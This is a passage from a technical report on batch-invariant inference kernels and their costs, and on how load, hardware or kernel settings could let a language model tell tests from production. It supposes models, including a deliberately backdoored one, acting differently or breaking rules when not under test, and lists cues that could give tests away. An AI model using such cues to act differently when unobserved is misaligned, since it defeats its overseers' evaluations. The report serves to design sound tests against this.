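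A change in the kind of traffic can slow serving much more. When Xin and colleagues served long documents on Qwen with settings tuned for chats, one test took 4.17 times as long as with the right settings. The median wait for the first token rose from 0.24 to 4.75 seconds.

### Writing batch-invariant kernels automatically

All these methods need at least some kernels with a fixed order of addition, and new models and chips keep requiring new ones. AI agents now write many kernels, but they are usually judged only on correctness and speed. In October 2026, Bao and colleagues presented BIEvolve, which adds batch invariance as a third requirement.

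BIEvolve first checks the kernel's code and rejects the kernel if the batch size can influence a protected setting, such as the number of splits. It then runs the kernel on the same input in different batches and compares the results bit for bit. If the kernel fails either check, BIEvolve sends the agent the error so it can try again. On a set of 200 kernels, the code check found 83% of known violations and the run check found 55%. Together they found 92%, and wrongly rejected 2% of the kernels with no known violation.

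When Bao and colleagues added BIEvolve to three kernel-writing agents, the share of correct kernels with no confirmed violation rose from 67.6% to 91.9%, and the kernels kept 91.8% of their average speedup over reference versions. They lost more of the speedup on tasks where the agent's original kernel had depended on the batch, which suggests some of the original speed came from that dependence. The tests covered individual kernels, so they don't show how fast or repeatable a complete server would be. A single faulty kernel could also make a whole model's output depend on load.

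### Comparing the costs

Most of the high figures for the deterministic modes come from researchers who were presenting a faster alternative. The table compares each method with the standard settings of the same engine:

| Method | Measured by | Models | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed kernels in vLLM | Thinking Machines, own method | Qwen3-8B | 1.6 times the total time |
| SGLang's deterministic mode | LMSYS, own method | Qwen3-8B | 1.24–1.55 times the total time |
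| SGLang's deterministic mode | Gond and colleagues, rival | Llama-3.1-8B | 24–36% less throughput |
| SGLang's deterministic mode | Xin and colleagues, rival | Llama-3.1-70B, Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1.59–6.34 times the latency per token |
| vLLM's batch-invariant mode | Zhao and colleagues, rival | Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3, Hy3 | Up to 74% less throughput |
| vLLM's batch-invariant mode | Xin and colleagues, rival | Llama-3.1-70B, Qwen3-30B-A3B | 2.83–10.3 times the latency per token |
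| LLM-42, checking 1 request in 11 | Gond and colleagues, own method | Llama-3.1-8B | 2% less throughput |
| LLM-42, checking every request | Xin and colleagues, rival | Llama-3.1-8B | About 4.1–5.4 times the median latency |
| CoRun | Zhao and colleagues, own method | Qwen3-235B | 17% lower peak decode speed, and slower prefill |
| Detent | Xin and colleagues, own method | Llama-3.1-70B, Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1.04–1.17 times the latency per token |

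The same slowdown can look very different when measured by throughput than by latency. A standard server that can just keep up with 10 requests per second can handle only 6.7 in a deterministic mode that is 1.5 times slower. If requests keep arriving at 10 per second, 200 will be waiting after a minute and 400 after two, so the measured latency depends largely on how long the test lasts.

Queueing explains much of the tenfold figure. Xin and colleagues note that the largest gaps between Detent and the deterministic modes come from tests in which the queue kept growing. When they ran each system at a load it could sustain, the deterministic modes took 2.0–2.3 times as long as Detent in the two cases they report. A single decode step in SGLang's deterministic mode took 1.36–2 times as long as a standard one, which is closer to what LMSYS measured. An operator who could add GPUs would avoid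 the queue, but would have to pay for the extra hardware.

### Use in production

Batch invariance is still optional in the two main open engines. SGLang's deterministic mode is off by default, according to its documentation page *Deterministic Inference*. The page lists reliability in production as one reason to use the mode, but when LMSYS introduced it, they recommended it mainly for debugging and reproducibility. vLLM and its version for Ascend chips both still label their batch-invariant modes as beta.

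vLLM's *Batch Invariant Feature and Performance Optimization* (2025), a public list of unfinished work, asks for volunteers to make the mode faster. It also lists support for speculative decoding, in which a cheap method proposes several tokens and the full model checks them together, and warns that this might be hard to add. An operator who relies on such speedups may have to give them up as well as accept slower kernels.

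Gond and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that deterministic inference was largely confined to debugging and verification. DeepSeek is the clearest exception since then. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on its V4 models, describes batch-invariant kernels for both training and inference and calls batch invariance a pivotal feature. DeepSeek decodes with a pair of kernels designed to preserve batch invariance and describes the added overhead as negligible. Another company that hosted the model with its own kernels would not necessarily get batch-invariant results.

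OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't seem to have said publicly whether their services are batch-invariant. Commercial services give varying answers at temperature 0, which suggests that many were not batch-invariant in 2025. If a developer turns on a deterministic mode only for tests, the tests become repeatable, but production traffic still runs on kernels that round differently.

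## What batch invariance leaves, and how to test for dependence on load

Batch invariance removes the load signal completely, but only if tests and production share everything else. In the earlier notation, a request's output is *y* = F(x, s; M, D, T; B), and batch invariance means that the batch state *B* never changes *y*. With the same model *M*, deployment *D* and kernel settings *T*, the same prompt and seed therefore give the same bits in a quiet test and on a busy production server. Each observation of these outputs has a likelihood ratio of 1, so even many observations together give no evidence about load.

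This holds for any weights, so a developer doesn't have to find out what a model has learned. Even a model deliberately trained to respond to load has nothing to respond to. The intermediate numbers don't all have to match, either. LLM-42's fast passes still round differently as load changes, but its checks keep the differences out of the answer.

### Different hardware, software or numbers of GPUs

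Tests and production often differ in more than load. vLLM's documentation page *Reproducibility* promises repeatable results only on the same hardware and vLLM version. A company that uses several kinds of chip can't meet the hardware condition everywhere. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that it served Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, NVIDIA GPUs and Google's TPUs. It has strict equivalence standards for the three, but they are meant to ensure answers of the same quality rather than bitwise-identical results.

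Wimbauer and colleagues give a small example of how results differ between chips. Their calculation amounts to adding 10,000 products of 0.02 and 0.005, which should give exactly 1. In single precision, an A100 gave about 0.99999994 and an H100 about 0.99999905.

The number of GPUs can also affect rounding. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) studies tensor parallelism, which divides a model's weight matrices among several GPUs. For some matrices, each GPU computes complete sums for its own part of the output, so the number of GPUs doesn't affect the rounding. For others, each GPU computes only part of each sum and an all-reduce combines the parts, so going from two GPUs to four regroups the additions.

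One experiment ran Qwen3-8B on AIME problems in 12 setups, one for each combination of GPU count (1, 2, 4 or 8) and batch size (8, 16 or 32). The random seeds were the same in every setup.

| Kernels | Average number of different answers across 12 setups |
|---|---|
| Standard | 12.00 |
| Batch-invariant | 7.87 |
| Batch-invariant, with one fixed order across GPUs | 1 |

With one or two GPUs, the batch-invariant kernels gave the same answer at every batch size, but the one-GPU answer differed from the two-GPU answer. With four or eight GPUs, the answer also varied with batch size, because these kernels did not control the all-reduce. One answer each for one and two GPUs, and up to three each for four and eight, makes at most 8 different answers, close to the measured average. The method in the last row adds numbers in pairs along the same tree regardless of the number of GPUs. In a speed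 test on four GPUs, it took 22–63% longer than standard serving.

Adding more copies of a server at busy times doesn't cause this problem, since it only changes how many requests each copy handles, but testing with a simple script might. When Verma ran the same 256 math prompts through Qwen3-8B, Hugging Face Transformers produced 24 tokens per second with one prompt at a time and 654 in batches of 32, while vLLM produced 13,393. The two programs also use different kernels, so a test in Transformers may round differently from production in vLLM. Verma advises developers to check that a benchmark uses the engine they intend to use in production.

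None of these differences indicates load, but they could separate tests from production at least as well as load could. If every test ran on A100s and every user's request on H100s, the difference would be present at every token and would not fluctuate with traffic. The FloatDoor experiment described earlier shows that a model's weights can make its behaviour depend on such a difference.

### Settings and neighbours that bring the signal back

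The kernel settings can differ even on identical machines, as Detent's did between low and high load in the GSM8K tests. Qwen3-30B-A3B solved 1,233 of the 1,319 problems with the low-load settings and 1,242 with the high-load settings, so at least nine answers changed. Xin and colleagues point out that the answers depend on Detent's settings, not the load. But if an operator chooses the settings according to load, the answers depend on the load too.

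Detent stops with an error if a batch violates the conditions for its fixed settings. This interrupts the service, but silently switching to another kernel would let load affect the rounding again.

Shared FP8 scales, described earlier, also undo the guarantee, whatever the kernels do.

Xin and colleagues also found a gap in SGLang's deterministic mode. With a fixed seed, a request's output changed in all 20 checks where one other request in the batch used greedy decoding or top-p sampling. It stayed the same when every request used plain temperature sampling. A test usually applies one sampling method throughout, while users of a public service may choose their own, so the mix of methods could distinguish a test from public use even at equal load. But if only the random draws change and not the logits, a model can learn little from this, because one random draw looks like any other.

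One version of vLLM's documentation on batch invariance lists chunked prefill, prefix caching and preemption under scheduling limitations. In preemption, a server that runs short of memory evicts a request's cache and recomputes it later, so tokens that it had decoded one by one may go through prefill together. If prefill and decoding group the additions differently, the request's numerical results change only when the server is busy enough to preempt it.

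Faults can break batch invariance on particular hardware. *Investigating Flaky test_eagle_dp*, a developer's blog post, describes a test of vLLM's batch-invariant mode that checks whether greedy decoding produces the same text with and without speculative decoding, as it should. The test passed on most hardware but failed intermittently on L4 GPUs, which the post calls a batch invariance failure. A developer therefore has to check batch invariance on every type of GPU in use.

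### Batch invariance only in tests

Batch-invariant serving is slower, so operators may want to use it only where repeatability matters. Gond and colleagues argue that real systems need determinism only for selected tasks, such as evaluation and auditing, and they designed LLM-42 so that determinism can be turned on for individual requests.

Turning on a deterministic mode only for tests makes sense for reproducibility, but it could make tests easier to tell from production. On ordinary kernels, a test that fills the batch can round just like production at a busy hour. In deterministic mode, the test uses one fixed order of addition that production may never use. With LLM-42, the difference would also persist in the cache, because a checked request keeps keys and values from the checking pass and an unchecked request does not.

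The batch-invariant kernels in *DeepSeek-V4* avoid this problem because they run in production as well as in tests. A developer who can't use such kernels in production would do better to run the main tests on ordinary production kernels and keep the deterministic mode for comparison.

### Load without any numerical trace

A model that only reads a prompt and writes an answer can't detect how long a pass took, because time doesn't enter the computation. An agent with tools can, because its prompt *x* includes whatever the tools return, and load can affect what they return. The batch-invariance guarantee covers only requests with the same *x*.

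In the earlier LLM-42 test with 11 requests, each request took about 12 seconds per 1,000 tokens in SGLang's standard mode and 27 in its deterministic mode. An agent that checked a clock before and after writing a long passage could notice a difference that large. Time-outs and rate-limit errors may also reveal that a server is busy, and the time of day is another clue. A developer can simulate the clock in a test, but an agent could recognize the test if the simulated times conflicted with other evidence.

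### Other remedies

A developer can make load uninformative without changing the kernels. The most direct way is to run the tests on production servers, as Anthropic decided to do continuously after its 2025 faults. If test requests share batches with users' requests and arrive at the same times of day, load provides no evidence about which requests are tests.

Testing in production can't work before release, when the model has no production traffic. The developer can fill a test server with recorded or synthetic requests, but then has to match the lengths, timing and reuse of cached prompts found in real traffic. A sample from production can also miss part of the system. One fault at Anthropic sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for a longer context. It affected 0.8% of the model's requests at first and 16% in the worst hour, after a routine change in load balancing. Follow-up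 requests tended to return to the same server, so a tester who started on the right server would probably have stayed there. Tests in production therefore need many separate sessions.

Before release, the developer can randomize load during tests by drawing the load for each run from the range expected in production, so that a model can't associate tests with any particular load. The overall average may still hide a dependence on load. If a behaviour occurs in 1% of runs at most loads but in 3% at loads that make up a tenth of the runs, the overall rate is 1.2%, which looks unremarkable. To detect the dependence, the developer has to record the load of every run and compare the rates at different loads.

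Wimbauer and colleagues also suggest adding noise to stop outsiders from identifying a serving stack, since they consider a single unified stack unrealistic in production. The noise has to be large enough to flip some answers that would otherwise be stable. They think most everyday uses could tolerate this, but medical or safety-critical uses might not.

Random sampling adds noise only after the model has computed its logits, so it obscures the effect of load in the text but not in the model's activations. Noise in the weights or the input affects the activations too, but averaging over enough tokens can still reveal a consistent shift. With ten times as much noise, a model would have to average over 100 times as many independent tokens to detect the same shift.

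### A test for dependence on load

A developer can also measure directly whether load changes what a model does. Kadadekar provides the closest existing template. That study ran prompts that test refusals at batch sizes from 1 to 32, used ordinary knowledge and reasoning questions as a control, and repeated suspicious cases in vLLM's batch-invariant mode. A test for dependence on load could follow these steps:

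1. Choose one behaviour, such as taking a forbidden action in an agent task. Before any runs, write down how to score it, which two loads to compare and how many runs to do.
2. Run the same prompts at both loads on the production stack. One load should match the developer's usual tests and the other a typical production server. Background requests keep the batch at the chosen size.
3. Record the actual batch in every pass. In one of Kadadekar's experiments, most shared batches could not be confirmed, which makes a real effect harder to find.
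4. Alternate between the loads, and repeat them on several servers, so that a fault on one machine or at one time of day doesn't look like an effect of load.
5. Repeat the whole comparison with batch-invariant kernels, as a control arm.
6. Score the answers without knowing the load. In one of Kadadekar's experiments, the model that judged the answers saw only the prompt and the response.

The control arm helps to explain any difference between the loads:

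| Standard kernels | Batch-invariant kernels | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Same rate | Same rate | No dependence large enough for the test to detect |
| Rate shifts | Same rate | Behaviour depends on load through the numbers |
| Rate shifts | Rate shifts | Another cause, such as time-outs or visible timings |

The relevant comparison is between loads within each arm, because the batch-invariant kernels round differently from the standard ones, and that alone may make the overall rate differ between the arms.

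Before relying on the control arm, the developer should check that it is batch-invariant. Xin and colleagues ran 26 bit-level checks and nine harder ones, which batch a request with 1 to 32 others that are short, long or a mix. The standard engines failed four to seven of the harder checks, while Detent and the engines' deterministic modes passed all nine. Bao and colleagues make passing such checks a condition for accepting a new kernel, but the checks cover only the batches that someone chose to test.

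The thresholds in kernel selection provide another control. Under the attention rule described earlier, batches of 40 and 60 long requests both use two splits. If no other operation switches kernels between those sizes, a model that responds to rounding should behave the same at both. A difference in behavior would suggest another cause.

### Why changed text is not enough

Different wording under different loads doesn't by itself show that a model has learned to respond to load. Small numerical differences can flip near-ties between tokens, and this changes the wording of many answers even in models with no known reason to respond to load.

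The direction of the changes is more informative than their number. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 prompts at two loads and the behaviour differs on 40 of them. If it appears only at high load on 21 prompts and only at low load on 19, its rate is just 0.2 percentage points higher at high load. If the split is 35 to 5, the rate is 3 points higher. If changes were equally likely in either direction, a split at least as uneven as 35 to 5 would occur about once in 700,000 tests.

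Text changes still help decide which models to test. Among Kadadekar's 15 models, those whose outputs changed more with the batch also had more changes in refusals (correlation 0.91). The type of alignment training had no detectable relationship with such changes.

A directed shift shows that behaviour depends on load, but not that the model recognizes deployment. Reduced accuracy on a busy server could also make an agent break more rules. If accuracy on ordinary questions falls by a similar amount, a general loss of quality is the more likely explanation.

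### How many runs the test needs

To distinguish a rate p₁ from a rate p₂, the number of independent runs at each load is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.842)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when the true rates are equal. The 0.842 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a difference of the chosen size. For rates of 1% and 3%,

n = 7.85 · (0.0099 + 0.0291) / 0.0004 ≈ 765

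With 765 runs at each load, the developer would expect to see the behaviour about 8 times at one load and 23 times at the other. Smaller differences need many more runs:

| Rate at one load | Rate at the other | Runs at each load |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 280 |
| 1% | 3% | 765 |
| 1% | 2% | 2,320 |
| 1% | 1.5% | 7,750 |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 7,830 |

Even if all the changes in Kadadekar's hand-checked estimate went in one direction, raising a rate from 1% to 1.16%, reliably detecting the shift would take about 65,500 runs at each load. A test with 765 runs can find a strong learned response, but it will miss accidental effects of the size measured so far.

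The formula assumes the two groups of runs are unrelated. Using the same prompts at both loads can reduce the number needed, because the developer can compare each prompt's results at the two loads. In the best case, where load adds the behaviour on some prompts and removes it on none, about 390 prompts would be enough to tell 1% from 3%. Since the developer can't know this beforehand, planning for 765 is safer.

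Runs, like an outside observer's repeated questions, count as independent only if something relevant varies between them. The developer needs to vary the prompts or, with random sampling, the seeds. Samples from one prompt tend to resemble each other even with different seeds, so sampling 765 prompts once each provides more evidence than sampling 153 prompts five times each.

Comparing more loads also raises the number of runs needed. Four loads allow six pairwise comparisons, and if each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is much higher. Dividing the 5% among the six comparisons corrects for this but raises the requirement to about 1,180 runs at each load. Choosing one main comparison in advance and treating the rest as exploratory requires fewer runs.

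A negative result only limits how large the effect could be. If the behaviour appeared in 8 of 765 runs at each load, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would extend about 1 percentage point either side of zero. On a service that handles a million similar requests a day, a shift of 1 percentage point would affect 10,000 of them.

The result also applies only to the kind of prompt tested. A model that recognizes a test from the prompt's text may behave well at every load, even if load would influence it when the text is ambiguous. The prompts should therefore resemble real requests as closely as possible, and some should be ones the model can't reliably classify as tests or real use.
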